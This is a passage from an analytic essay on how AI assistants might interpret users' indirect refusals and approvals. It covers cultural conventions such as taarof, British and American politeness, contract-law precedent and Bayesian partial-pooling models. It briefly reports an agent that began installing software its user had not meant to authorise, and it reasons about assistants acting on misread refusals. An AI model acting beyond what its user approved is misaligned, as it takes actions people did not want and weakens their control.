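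Units are an easy case, because countries standardize them. Miao and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and warned that adapting to a user's presumed culture in other ways can reinforce stereotypes and overlook people who belong to two cultures. Still, their results suggest that a designer who wants a system to use a group prior should tell it to, rather than rely on it to make the connection itself.

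### Teaching a convention

A developer can also teach a model a group's conventions. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B, which initially got 37.2% of the taarof scenes in their test set right. Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 57.6%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on scenes paired with good responses, reached only 59.0%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on a good and a bad response to the same scene, reached 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%.

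Preference training also raised the model's score on scenes where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so the gain doesn't seem to come from teaching it to decline everything. The evidence is thin, however, because that is an increase from 17 to 19 scenes out of 27. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training responses and judged the results, so the model may have partly learned to give responses that GPT-4 rates highly.

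Training on more text from the community seems to be a poor substitute. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests that the models scored low on taarof because they had learned mostly from other languages. But Dorna, which had extra Persian training, scored 40.7% on the scenes that called for taarof, slightly below its base model's 41.7%.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues found a more worrying pattern when they tested seven small models on Persian customs and superstitions. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Dorna2, a version further trained on Persian text. The original model accepted 63% of correct descriptions of a custom and rejected 73% of violations, while the Persian version accepted 91% but rejected only 30%. If the two kinds of question count equally, accuracy fell from 68% to about 61%. The extra Persian text made the model more likely to agree with statements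 about Persian customs, including false ones.

### Declining like a guest, reading like an assistant

TaarofBench tests whether a model behaves properly as a guest, an employee or a friend. An assistant instead has to decide whether its own user's "no, thank you" is final. Only about a quarter of the scenes require the model to recognize a taarof phrase from the other speaker, and even in those, its score depends on how it responds.

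*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) provides some more direct evidence about reading refusals. It describes tests in which one model judged other models' responses to requests. The English refusals began with phrases like "I cannot do", whereas Farsi refusals tended to begin with an explanation, and many never stated the refusal outright. The judge missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the beginning of the response.

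Models wrote those refusals, so they may not resemble what Persian users write. But the judge failed when a refusal didn't come where English refusals usually do, which is the kind of mistake that supporters of group conventions predict. An agent that read messages the same way could go ahead with something its user had just declined.

An assistant that discounted a first "no" would also need to know the conventions for making a refusal final. According to one of the references behind TaarofBench, a guest who really is full may have to insist.

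In one uncomfortable scene, a guest has turned down chocolate a couple of times because they are full, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." The benchmark's expected response is to accept the chocolate out of respect, even if the guest doesn't intend to eat it. A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" If an AI assistant pressed a user this way to buy something, most people would side with that participant.

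All five models in the study date from 2024, so their scores don't describe current systems. Some evidence suggests that the wider problem persists. *PILAPS* (2026), a newer test with 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Mandarin, covers eight ways in which speakers mean more than they literally say. Models' performance varied between the two languages, and testing only in English hid systematic differences. But *PILAPS* tests indirect meaning in general, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models read refusals.

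### British and American English

Group differences can also matter between people who share a language. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) examines how British and American speakers interpret words such as "quite" and "very", and why their interpretations differ.

In the first experiment, 23 British and 26 American participants read short scenes containing remarks like "You've been very helpful" and rated how helpful the speaker had found the other person. Compared with the same remark without a modifier, "quite" lowered ratings more for British participants than for Americans, and "very" raised them more. The two groups did not differ reliably on "slightly", "kind of" or "extremely".

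In the second experiment, the description came from a narrator, who has no reason to be polite, instead of the speaker. Among 39 participants, the national difference in interpreting "very" disappeared but the difference for "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" has a somewhat different literal meaning in the two countries. In the third experiment, 40 participants rated how polite the original remarks were. Differences in perceived politeness did not explain the differences in interpretation.

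Machino and colleagues then fitted a Rational Speech Act model, which is a mathematical account of how listeners work out what speakers mean. It starts with an imaginary literal listener who knows only what the words mean:

P_L0(s | w) ∝ [w](s) × P(s)

Here, s is the true state of affairs, such as how helpful someone was, and w is the wording. The term [w](s) is 1 if the wording fits that state and close to 0 if it doesn't. P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

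The speaker chooses words with this listener in mind. The utility of a wording depends on how well it informs the listener, how kind it is and how much effort it takes:

U(w | s) = φ_i × ln P_L0(s | w) + φ_s × U_s(w) − C(w)

The weights φ_i and φ_s say how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind, U_s(w) is the kindness of the wording, and C(w) is its cost. The speaker uses wordings with higher utility more often, with probability P_S(w | s) proportional to exp U(w | s). Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the wording to what the speaker probably meant:

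P_L1(s | w) ∝ P_S(w | s) × P(s)

This last step applies Bayes' rule again, but the model now calculates from people's goals how often they would use a phrase, instead of taking that frequency as given.

For example, suppose a user is equally likely to be refusing or undecided, and can say only "no" or "I'll think about it". Taken literally, "no" fits only a refusal, while "I'll think about it" fits both. An undecided user will therefore say "I'll think about it". A user who is refusing has to weigh the vagueness of that answer against the rudeness of "no".

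In a model that gives being informative a weight of 1 and ignores the length of phrases, a third of refusals take the form "I'll think about it" if a plain "no" carries no penalty for rudeness, and that reply is a refusal with probability 25%. If the penalty is 2 units of utility, 79% of refusals take that form and the probability rises to 44%. The words have the same literal meaning in both cases, so to interpret them a listener also needs to know how rude a plain "no" is in the speaker's community.

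The researchers compared versions of the model that differed in which parts could vary between the British and American groups. Log loss measures how badly each version predicted the participants' ratings, so lower is better. AIC and BIC add a penalty for extra parameters, which is larger for BIC.

| What can differ between the groups | Parameters | Log loss | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 11,250 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
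| Weight on kindness | 16 | 11,250 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Cost and weight on being informative | 17 | 11,236 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Literal meaning of "quite" | 17 | 11,226 | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| All literal meanings | 27 | 11,219 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | 11,194 | 22,448 | 22,631 |

Letting everything differ reduced the log loss by 56, or about half a percent. Machino and colleagues prefer that version, which has the best AIC, but its BIC is worse than that of the version with no group differences. By BIC, the stricter standard, the best version treats the two groups identically except for the meaning of "quite". The weight on kindness, which produced the whole effect in my invented example, made no difference here. The researchers suggest that their politeness ratings may have been a poor measure of it, or that they averaged over too many different communities within each country.

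This modestly supports starting from group conventions. It suggests a system should learn which expressions differ between groups, rather than adjust everything a British user says. Even the rule about "quite" needs care, because the British participants gave it a weaker reading only with negative words such as "boring". This study gives an assistant no good reason to treat a British user's "quite pleased" about a draft contract as fainter praise than an American's.

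The study also didn't test replies to requests for permission. British and American English are very close, and the differences could well be larger between less similar communities.

### Is this just stereotyping?

An obvious objection to starting from group conventions is that it judges people by their nationality or native language. A user who says "I'll think about it" may resent an assistant that takes this as a refusal because of where they come from.

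Supporters reply that a group prior is only a starting probability that the system can revise, while a stereotype would stay the same despite the evidence. Suppose the system begins 80% sure, or at odds of 4 to 1, that a user follows the first invented community's conventions. The user says "I'll think about it" and later turns out to have been undecided. Open answers take this form twice as often in the second community, so the odds fall by half, to 2 to 1. After two such replies the odds are even, and after four the system is only 20% sure of its original guess.

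This is a good reply if the system does revise its guess. If it remembers nothing between conversations, or never finds out what the user meant, it will make the same assumption every time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, predicts that memory and more information about users will help systems adapt to a user's norms, but reports little evidence so far that they do.

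A revisable prior can also contain prejudice. In the taarof scenes, Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved as expected 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man. Some of its responses relied on gender stereotypes that had nothing to do with the custom. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, it declined, saying that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". Declining was correct, but a system that had learned to decline for this reason could make serious mistakes in other situations.

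White and colleagues built a system that revises its guess about a partner's background. It plays Codenames Duet, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other picks the matching words from a board. The system has a separate model of how each group interprets clues, learned from records of games between people. During play, it checks which model best predicts its partner's guesses and chooses clues to suit that group. The system won more games than the baseline, although its partners were simulated.

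The groups in that study were based on education, politics, age and religion as well as country, so the method doesn't depend on nationality. But it can only reassign a partner from one group to another. Someone whose habits match no group will get the conventions of the closest one, however long they play.

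## The case for learning each user's own conventions

The best argument for learning from a user's own replies is that some people's habits match no group. If an assistant remembers that the last four times a user said "I'll think about it", she came back within a day and said yes, it doesn't have to decide whether she counts as British, Iranian or both.

Supporters of this view argue that the assistant needs to know what a particular user means by a particular reply. The habits of other people from her country matter only because she may share them, and her own past replies show whether she does. If a system had exact figures for her own replies to use in Bayes' rule, learning her nationality would not change how it interpreted them. No real system has exact figures, and on the first day it has no figures for a new user at all.

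They also reply to Lewis's argument that a convention needs a community by saying that two people can be enough. The philosopher Donald Davidson took this idea furthest. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) explains that he thought people enter a conversation with a "prior theory" of how to interpret each other and revise it into a "passing theory" as they talk. They understand each other when their passing theories coincide. Davidson concluded in 1986 that "there is no such thing as a language" and gave up on explaining communication by convention. You can reject that conclusion and still accept that what a speaker and listener have worked out together can override what a word usually means. Even on his account, though, the listener has to get a prior theory from somewhere before the conversation starts.

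### Words that work between two people

Psychologists have studied such private meanings with repeated reference games. One person describes a picture so that a partner can choose it from a set, and the pair goes through the same pictures several times. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs ran a classic version in 1986, which Hawkins and colleagues review along with later work. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". People who missed the earlier rounds often can't tell what the short descriptions refer to.

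In 1992, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds. The speakers went back to long descriptions of the pictures and worked out new short labels with the second partner, so the earlier labels had not simply become the speakers' own names for the pictures. Misunderstandings were rare throughout, at about 2.3%.

In 1996, Brennan and Clark called this kind of agreement a "conceptual pact", in which two people temporarily settle on a way of thinking about an object and a name that goes with it. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan had a speaker and a listener settle on an expression for an object, and then either the same speaker or a new one used a different expression for it. Listeners were slower to look at the object when the original speaker made the change than when a new speaker did. They apparently expected their partner to keep to the agreed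 expression unless the partner meant something else.

An assistant could use the same expectation. If a user has approved every purchase for a year with "yes, go ahead" and one day writes "I suppose so", the change suggests reluctance, even if "I suppose so" is a normal way to agree where she lives. A system that used only the group convention would have no reason to question her approval.

Psychologists still disagree about how early in comprehension listeners use this knowledge of a partner. According to Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, the first eye-tracking studies suggested that listeners start from their own point of view and use what they share with the speaker mainly to correct themselves, while later studies found that shared knowledge has effects from the earliest moments. A reanalysis of Metzing and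 Brennan's data in *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue* supports the view that these effects can come early. The timing matters a lot for theories of the mind, but it hardly matters for software, which can look up a user's record before it answers.

A bigger limitation is that these experiments involve naming pictures. Both players want the listener to choose correctly, so a speaker whose partner picks the wrong picture has good reason to say so. Someone who refuses politely, by contrast, may prefer to stay vague and may let a misunderstanding pass. The experiments show that people can learn a partner's private meanings within minutes, but under conditions that make learning easy.

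They also point to a risk for long-standing users. As people get used to an assistant, their replies will probably shrink to "yup" or a thumbs-up, which work only if the assistant remembers what came before. The speakers in the 1992 study went back to long descriptions when they had a new partner. A user whose assistant has lost its memory in an update may not realize they need to do the same, and so will keep sending replies that the new version can't interpret.

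As people work with more partners, they begin to carry conventions over from one to the next. In a 2010 study by Fay and colleagues, four groups of eight people played a drawing game in which each person was paired with the other seven in turn. People started more or less afresh with their first few new partners, but their opening drawings with later partners looked increasingly like the ones they had settled on before. Four groups is a very small sample, though the result fits the model that Hawkins and colleagues propose, in which people learn about their partner and their community at the same time.

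### How contract law ranks the evidence

Courts have long had to decide whether to interpret an unclear expression by general custom or by the parties' own habits. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for commercial dealings that each US state enacts separately, sets an order of priority. The table follows the New York version, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014). The last column is an analogy and not part of the law.

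| Evidence of meaning, strongest first | What it covers | Nearest equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Express terms | What the agreement states | A preference the user has stated |
| Course of performance | How the parties have carried out this agreement so far | The user's replies earlier in the same task |
| Course of dealing | How the parties behaved in previous transactions | The user's replies in earlier tasks |
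| Usage of trade | A practice so regular in a place, vocation or trade that people can expect it | What is usual among speakers of the user's language or people of the same background |

A court ranks what two parties have done with each other above what people in their trade usually do, which is the order that supporters of individual learning want. But it does this only when it can't reasonably reconcile the different kinds of evidence. Otherwise, trade usage still helps to explain an agreement and can fill its gaps.

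The Code is also stricter about trade usage than most designers would be about a group prior. A party that relies on a usage must prove, as facts, that it exists and how far it extends, and must warn the other side in time to avoid unfair surprise. The usage must come from the parties' own trade or be one that they know or should know about. An assistant that assigns a user to a group because of her surname meets none of these conditions. She may never have learned the convention, and she gets no warning that the assistant is applying it.

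### A farmer's thumbs-up

The Code doesn't apply in Saskatchewan, Canada, but judges there also relied heavily on the parties' past dealings, including one party's earlier replies, in a dispute about an emoji.

South West Terminal, a grain company, had bought grain from Chris Achter's farm for years under roughly fifteen to twenty contracts. From 2020, the company's buyer, Kent Mickleborough, usually signed a contract and texted Achter a photo of it with a request to confirm. In March 2021, after a phone call, Mickleborough sent a contract for 87 tonnes of flax with the words "Please confirm flax contract", and Achter replied with a thumbs-up.

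The flax crop failed, and Achter delivered nothing. By the end of November, flax had risen from the contract price of $17 a bushel to $41, and the company sued for the difference. Achter said his thumbs-up meant only that he had received the contract, not that he agreed to it, and that he expected to see the full terms later.

In *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), the judge at the King's Bench for Saskatchewan decided against Achter and awarded the company C$82,200. He relied on both general usage and Achter's own habits. For general usage, he quoted an online dictionary that defines the thumbs-up as a sign of assent, approval or encouragement, "especially in western cultures". He wasn't sure how authoritative the dictionary was, but its definition matched his own experience. The stronger evidence came from three wheat contracts that Mickleborough had sent in the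 same way in 2020. Achter had replied "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and each time he had delivered the grain and taken payment.

The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan, in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), upheld the decision. Chief Justice Leurer wrote that the judge would have been wrong to treat a thumbs-up as always meaning "I agree". The judge had instead asked what it meant between these two people, and their earlier dealings were "foundational" to his answer. All three appeal judges agreed there was a contract, although one thought the emoji did not count as the signature the law required. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025), refused to hear a further appeal.

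The earlier replies contained no emoji, and no two used the same words. The judge had learned that when Mickleborough asked Achter to confirm a contract, a short positive reply closed the deal. A list of what each word means to each user would have had no entry for the thumbs-up, so an assistant should record each reply together with the question it answered.

The judge could also learn a lot from three replies because the judge knew what had followed each one. The seller delivered the wheat, and he would not have delivered hundreds of tonnes under a contract he had merely acknowledged. An assistant might learn less from fifty replies if it never finds out whether the user was happy with the result.

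Still, the record wasn't a perfect guide. Achter said the earlier contracts were for grain he had already harvested, while the flax had not been planted, so he was taking a much bigger risk. The appeal court treated this as relevant but not decisive. Users of an assistant could make the same complaint. Someone who answers "ok" to restaurant bookings without reading them may expect the assistant to be more careful with a loan application.

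The court and an assistant differ most in what they are trying to establish. Under Canadian contract law, the judge had to decide how Achter's reply would have looked to a reasonable person in Mickleborough's position who knew the background. What Achter privately meant did not settle the matter. This rule protects the other party, who may have made plans based on the reply. An assistant works for the person who replied and has no such plans to protect. If Achter was telling the truth about what he meant, the court could still reasonably hold him to the contract, but an assistant that drew the same conclusion about its user would have made a mistake.

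### Learning from what happened next

To learn a user's conventions, an assistant would first save its question, the user's exact reply, what was at stake and how it interpreted the reply. It would then use what the user later did or said to decide what the reply had meant. The entries below are invented.

| Question | Reply | First reading | What happened later | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
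| Shall I book the early train? | "I'll think about it" | Open answer | The next day, she asks for the booking | Open answer |
| Shall I renew the magazine? | "I'll think about it" | Open answer | After a reminder, she says she had already turned it down | Refusal |
| Shall I send the draft? | "If you like" | Approval | She writes to the recipient to withdraw it | Probably a refusal |
| Shall I move the meeting? | "If you like" | Approval | Nothing | Unknown |

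The assistant has to keep its first reading separate from the outcome. If it recorded the last entry as an approval because it had first read it that way, it would be learning from its own guesses. The draft is also uncertain, since she may have approved it and then changed her mind.

A simple way to estimate the probability of a refusal from such a record is to divide the number of refusals plus one by the total plus two. With no history, this gives 50%, but the user's replies soon outweigh that starting value. If the user's first "I'll think about it" turns out to be a refusal, the estimate for the next one rises to 67%, and after eight refusals out of eight it is 90%.

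The estimate holds only while the assistant asks about similar things. If those eight replies were all about magazine subscriptions and the assistant then offers her a refund she has been waiting for, "I'll think about it" is much less likely to mean no.

### When nobody objects

The main difficulty is that the assistant often learns of a misreading only if the user objects. If it treats a polite refusal as approval and the user lets it go, the assistant can't distinguish its mistake from a correct reading. People who refuse indirectly may also be the least likely to object. The rest of this argument is reasoning, not a finding from a study.

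Suppose a user says "if you like" equally often when she approves and when she would rather the assistant didn't. The assistant goes ahead every time and counts each action without an objection as an approval. Let p be the true share of approvals and q the chance that she objects to an action she didn't want. The share that the assistant records as approvals is then

1 − q(1 − p)

| How often the user objects to unwanted actions | True share of approvals | Share the assistant records |
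|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Never | 50% | 100% |

The assistant is nearly right about a blunt user but badly wrong about a reticent one. More data won't help, because it only makes the assistant more confident in the wrong estimate. This should worry supporters of individual learning, since their method should most help users who refuse in unusual or indirect ways.

The assistant also can't correct for the problem by studying the objections more closely. If a user objects to 10% of its actions, she may have wanted the other 90% and objected to every action she didn't want. But she would leave the same record if she wanted only half of the actions and objected to one in five of the rest, or if she wanted none of them and objected to one in ten.

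It would be more accurate to treat silence as weak evidence. If a user objects to 90% of unwanted actions, silence is ten times as likely after a wanted action as after an unwanted one, so it raises the probability that the action was wanted from 50% to 91%. If a user objects to only 20%, silence is 1.25 times as likely and raises the probability to 56%. But the assistant needs to know which kind of user it has, and it can't learn that from the silence.

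It seems plausible that people who refuse indirectly object less, because someone who finds it awkward to say no may find it even more awkward to complain afterwards, when it sounds like blame. But she may also feel that she has already said no and be angrier than a blunt person would be. People may be less shy with software than with each other, and most will speak up about an unwanted charge of several hundred dollars. The problem is probably worst with small actions, which would also supply most of the assistant's record.

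Users might correct an assistant more readily when it mistakes a yes for a no than when it mistakes a no for a yes. If the assistant wrongly concludes that a user doesn't want a train booked, she still needs a ticket and will ask where it is. If so, an assistant that learned from both kinds of correction would drift towards treating ambiguous replies as approval.

Some users stay silent because they don't know anything has happened. In the Saskatchewan case, the judge remarked that Achter had never raised the contract with the company afterwards, apart from a brief conversation about a possible crop failure. But if Achter thought he had only acknowledged a message, he didn't know there was a contract to object to until the company wanted its flax. The head of the Cincinnati lab stopped his agent after twelve minutes, but Cuadros and Maiga report that he first had to ask, "Wait, what are you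 installing?"

Under section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as the New York State Senate prints it, a party's failure to object can help establish a course of performance only if that party knew what the other was doing and had an opportunity to object. An assistant could apply the same test to its record of a user's conventions, and record nothing from a user's silence when the user may not have seen what it did.

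### Getting better feedback

One remedy is to make objecting easier. The assistant can report each action immediately and offer a button that reverses it, so the user doesn't have to write a complaint. Reversals are imperfect evidence, because people also undo things they had wanted, and the button can't recall a contract that the supplier has already read. The assistant might delay sending such messages for ten minutes, but this helps only if the user sees the notice in time.

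The assistant could also occasionally ask the user whether it has read a reply correctly. It should choose some of these checks at random, because if it asks only when unsure, it will never discover the replies it confidently misreads. For the reticent user whose record shows 90% approvals when the true share is 50%, ten checks would almost certainly reveal the error if she answered honestly, because the chance of finding nine or more approvals would be only about 1%.

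A user may not answer honestly if the AI system asks afterward, "Was it all right that I sent it?", because the polite answer is yes. Asking before sending avoids this, because she can say no without criticizing something the system has already done.

The third remedy is to let users state their conventions and edit what the assistant has learned. A settings page could contain a line such as "When you say 'I'll think about it' about a purchase, I drop it", with a button to change it. Some people who would never complain about a particular purchase may be willing to correct a general rule. The head of the Cincinnati lab could have written that when he says "continué", he only means "keep talking".

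But he would have had to think of it beforehand, and people don't notice most of their verbal habits until somebody misunderstands them. Users would need less foresight if the assistant proposed a rule from its record and asked them to confirm it. If the assistant got the rule by counting silences, though, it may propose the wrong one, and a user who dislikes saying no may accept that too.

Stated preferences also go out of date. Express terms come first in the Code's ranking, but the parties' later conduct can still show that they have waived or changed a term. An assistant could treat a user's instructions similarly. If a user has told it to drop any purchase she says she'll think about, but has since come back three times to ask for a dropped purchase, it should ask whether the rule still holds.

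## The case for a group prior that individual evidence overrides

Supporters of a third view think an assistant can use both group conventions and individual habits. It can interpret a new user's first "I'll think about it" by what people who speak like her usually mean. Once it has learned what she meant on fifty occasions, other people's habits will hardly affect its interpretation.

Statisticians call this partial pooling: estimating each person from both their own data and the group's, and giving the group's data less weight as personal data accumulate. Hawkins and colleagues compare it with two simpler policies. Under complete pooling, a listener combines what she has heard from everyone and interprets every partner the same way, so she can't develop private meanings with any of them. Under no pooling, she keeps a separate record for each partner and starts from scratch with every stranger,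 so a community never acquires conventions of its own.

### Learning about a person and a community together

Their model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), has two levels. The upper level, Θ, represents what people in a community tend to mean by their words, including how much they differ. The lower level, φ_k, represents what one partner, k, means by them. If D_k is what the listener has observed of that partner, Bayes' rule gives

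P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) × P(φ_k | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first term on the right measures how well a guess about the partner fits what the partner has said and done. The second measures how common such a partner would be under a given guess about the community, and the third measures how plausible that guess about the community was to begin with. With little data, the second term dominates and the listener relies on the community's conventions. As data accumulate, the first term outweighs the second.

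The model allows for the chance that a person doesn't share a convention. A doctor who says "sclerotic aorta" should assume there is a good chance that a new patient doesn't know the term, and a much smaller chance that a new colleague doesn't. She should expect almost anyone to know "dog".

When a listener learns how one partner uses a word, she also revises her expectations of the community, but only a little, because that partner may be unusual. If several partners use a word the same way, she can be more confident that the next one will too. An assistant with many users could use this half of the model to learn group priors from replies whose meaning it has established, instead of taking them from etiquette guides.

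To test the model, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people online and put them in 23 groups of four. Each person played a picture-description game with the other three in turn, for sixteen rounds per partner, using four abstract figures. After every round, both players learned whether the listener had chosen correctly.

As in the older experiments, descriptions got shorter while players kept the same partner and longer again when the partner changed. If the fitted coefficients are read as natural logarithms, players used about 17% fewer words each time they went through the figures with the same partner, and about 54% more when the partner changed. On the same reading, their opening descriptions got about 18% shorter with each successive partner. Complete pooling can't explain the jump at a change of partner, and a model without any pooling can't explain why the opening descriptions got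 shorter.

Members of a group also came to use the same words as people they weren't currently playing with. In simulations of complete pooling, agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% after players changed partners, because the simulated players kept expecting the previous partner's words. The researchers found no such drop among real people.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since people who describe figures for an hour get better at it with any partner. Hawkins and colleagues concede that their data can't fully exclude this. Their best evidence against this explanation is that different groups settled on different words, which general skill at describing wouldn't produce.

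In a second experiment, people mostly developed words that made only the distinctions their task required. The researchers kept 127 pairs, who had to communicate with made-up words such as "niwa". At first, listeners chose the right object out of four only 19% of the time, about what guessing would give. Some pairs always had to tell very similar objects apart, and others never did. By the end, people who never had to reported an average of 2.3 words that each covered two objects, compared with 0.04 for those who always had to.

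If this also holds for approvals, a user and an assistant who deal only with calendar entries may come to use "not now" for both "later" and "never", because the difference doesn't matter there. That would become a problem the first time the assistant asked about a contract. But *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports that people extend a convention to new things that resemble the old ones, so an assistant has some reason to apply what it learned from a user's answer about one magazine subscription to their answer about another.

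All of this depends on feedback. Without it, the model leaves a listener with her prior expectations.

### A worked example

Suppose that "we'll see" is a refusal 80% of the time on average in group A and 20% of the time in group B. Individuals in both groups vary around these averages.

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. For group A, we can use Beta(8, 2), which gives a person's refusal rate p a probability density proportional to p⁷(1 − p). The average refusal rate is then 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. For group B, we can use Beta(2, 8), which has an average of 20%.

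Now suppose the assistant has found out what n of this user's "we'll see" replies meant, and that k of them were refusals. If her true rate is p, the probability of that record is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the prior for group A gives

p⁷⁺ᵏ(1 − p)¹⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ

which is the shape of Beta(8 + k, 2 + n − k). The average of that distribution is the new estimate of how likely her next "we'll see" is to be a refusal:

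(8 + k) / (10 + n)

The same estimate can be written as a weighted average of the group's rate and her own:

[10 / (10 + n)] × 0.80 + [n / (10 + n)] × (k / n)

The group therefore counts for as much as ten of her own replies. Its share of the total weight is half after ten replies and a tenth after ninety.

This works well for a typical member of group A, but it can make the assistant worse for an atypical one. Suppose a user's true rate is 20% but the system has put her in group A, perhaps because of her locale setting. After five replies, one of them a refusal, the system still estimates a 9/15, or 0.60, probability that her next "we'll see" is a refusal. With a flat prior, which gives the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule from the previous section, the estimate would be 2/7, or 0.29, which is closer to her true rate.

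### When the label may be wrong

Supporters of partial pooling can reply that the mistake is treating the label as certain. Under Beta(8, 2), only about one in 50,000 members of group A would have a refusal rate of 20% or less. A system that can't revise the label has to treat this user as one of those rare members, although a wrong label is far more likely.

The alternative is a mixture prior, which divides its probability between the groups, for example 90% on A and 10% on B. Each resolved reply then updates the estimate of the user's refusal rate within each group, as before, and also shifts probability towards the group that better explains her record.

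For a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability of one refusal and four other replies, in any given order, is

a × b(b + 1)(b + 2)(b + 3) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)(a + b + 2)(a + b + 3)(a + b + 4)]

The denominator is the same for both groups, so only the numerators matter. The numerator is 8 × (2 × 3 × 4 × 5), or 960, for group A and 2 × (8 × 9 × 10 × 11), or 15,840, for group B. The record is 16.5 times as likely if she belongs to B, so the odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A become 9 to 16.5, and the probability of A falls from 90% to 35%.

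If she belongs to A, the estimate is still 0.60. If she belongs to B, it is (2 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 0.20. The mixture estimate, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.20, or 0.34.

| Starting point | Before any reply | Mislabelled user, after 1 refusal in 5 | Typical member of A, after 4 refusals in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, treated as certain | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% group A, 10% group B | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
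| Flat prior | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The mixture is only slightly worse for a typical member of group A. She starts at 0.74 instead of 0.80, which is still much closer to the truth than the flat prior's 0.50. The mislabelled user benefits greatly, because a system certain of her label would need about thirty replies, six of them refusals, to get down to 0.35. In this example, much of the harm comes from treating the label as certain rather than from using the group at all.

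However, the mixture doesn't help her with her first reply, which the assistant judges 74% likely to be a refusal. The 90% also has to reflect how often the system's cues correctly identify the group.

Some evidence suggests that people reason similarly. In *Respect the code*, Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021) added a middle layer to the hierarchical model to represent each partner's community, which the speaker has to infer. They argue that speakers expect a new convention to carry over to other members of the same social group but not to people outside it.

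### Three ways to get the prior wrong

The conclusion about labels depends most on the ten in the formula. It reflects an assumption about how alike the group's members are, not how much data the designer has about them. A survey of a million people in group A could establish the 80% average very precisely and still find that individuals vary enormously.

Suppose the group's members vary widely, and that Beta(1.6, 0.4) describes them better. The average is still 80%, but the prior now has only as much weight as two of the user's own replies. After one refusal in five replies, the estimate is 2.6/7, or 0.37, even if the system is certain of the group label. A wide prior protects a mislabelled user almost as well as a mixture does. To tell how quickly individual evidence should override the prior, a designer needs to know the group's spread as well as its average.

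The mixture also helps less with a user who fits neither group. Suppose a user means no half the time when she says "we'll see", and five of her first ten replies were refusals. That record is equally likely in both groups, so the weights stay at 90% and 10% and the estimate is 0.62. The flat prior gives the correct estimate, 0.50. A designer could add a third component for people who match no known group, but it corrects the estimate slowly. With 80% on A, 10% on B and 10% on a flat prior, the estimate after the same ten replies is still 0.60.

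A designer can also prevent individual evidence from ever overriding the group prior by discounting old replies too quickly. Some discounting makes sense because people change. In many of their simulations, Hawkins and colleagues multiply the weight of each observation by 0.8 for every step back in time, which suited a short game with weak priors. At that rate, the weights in the example here (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on) never add up to more than five replies, while the group prior counts for ten.

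If the system forgot at that rate and treated the label as certain, its estimate for the mislabelled user would settle at around (8 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 0.60. With a factor of 0.98, her own replies could count for up to fifty, and the estimate would settle at around 0.30.

### Whether language models adapt to a partner

A developer can write these formulas into the software around a language model. It would be easier to give the model the user's earlier replies and let it adapt by itself, but current evidence suggests it may not adapt well.

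In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players described ten abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds, swapping roles each time. Some pairs were two people, some were a person and GPT-5, and some were two copies of GPT-5. The human players weren't told whether their partner was a person or GPT-5, and both players saw the result of every round.

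| Pair | Correct choices, first ten rounds | Correct choices, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |

Two copies of GPT-5 ended up with almost perfect scores, so the model could evidently settle on shared descriptions during a conversation. It did much worse when paired with a person. Pairs of people cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, mostly by comparing the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater. The copies of GPT-5 kept using geometric descriptions of more than 50 words. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

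Jones and colleagues report an exploratory result on learning from resolved replies. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, they found no significant difference between how often it kept a description that had worked and how often it kept one that had failed. In every other combination of speaker and listener, the speaker tended to keep descriptions that had worked and change those that had failed. Feedback was available to GPT-5 but had little visible effect on which descriptions it reused.

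In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to keep its descriptions short and compare the figures to familiar things. Its messages became as short as a person's, its accuracy improved, and it began to reuse successful descriptions. The mixed pairs were still significantly less accurate than pairs of people. The researchers suspect that the remaining gap comes from differences in how people and models interpret the figures.

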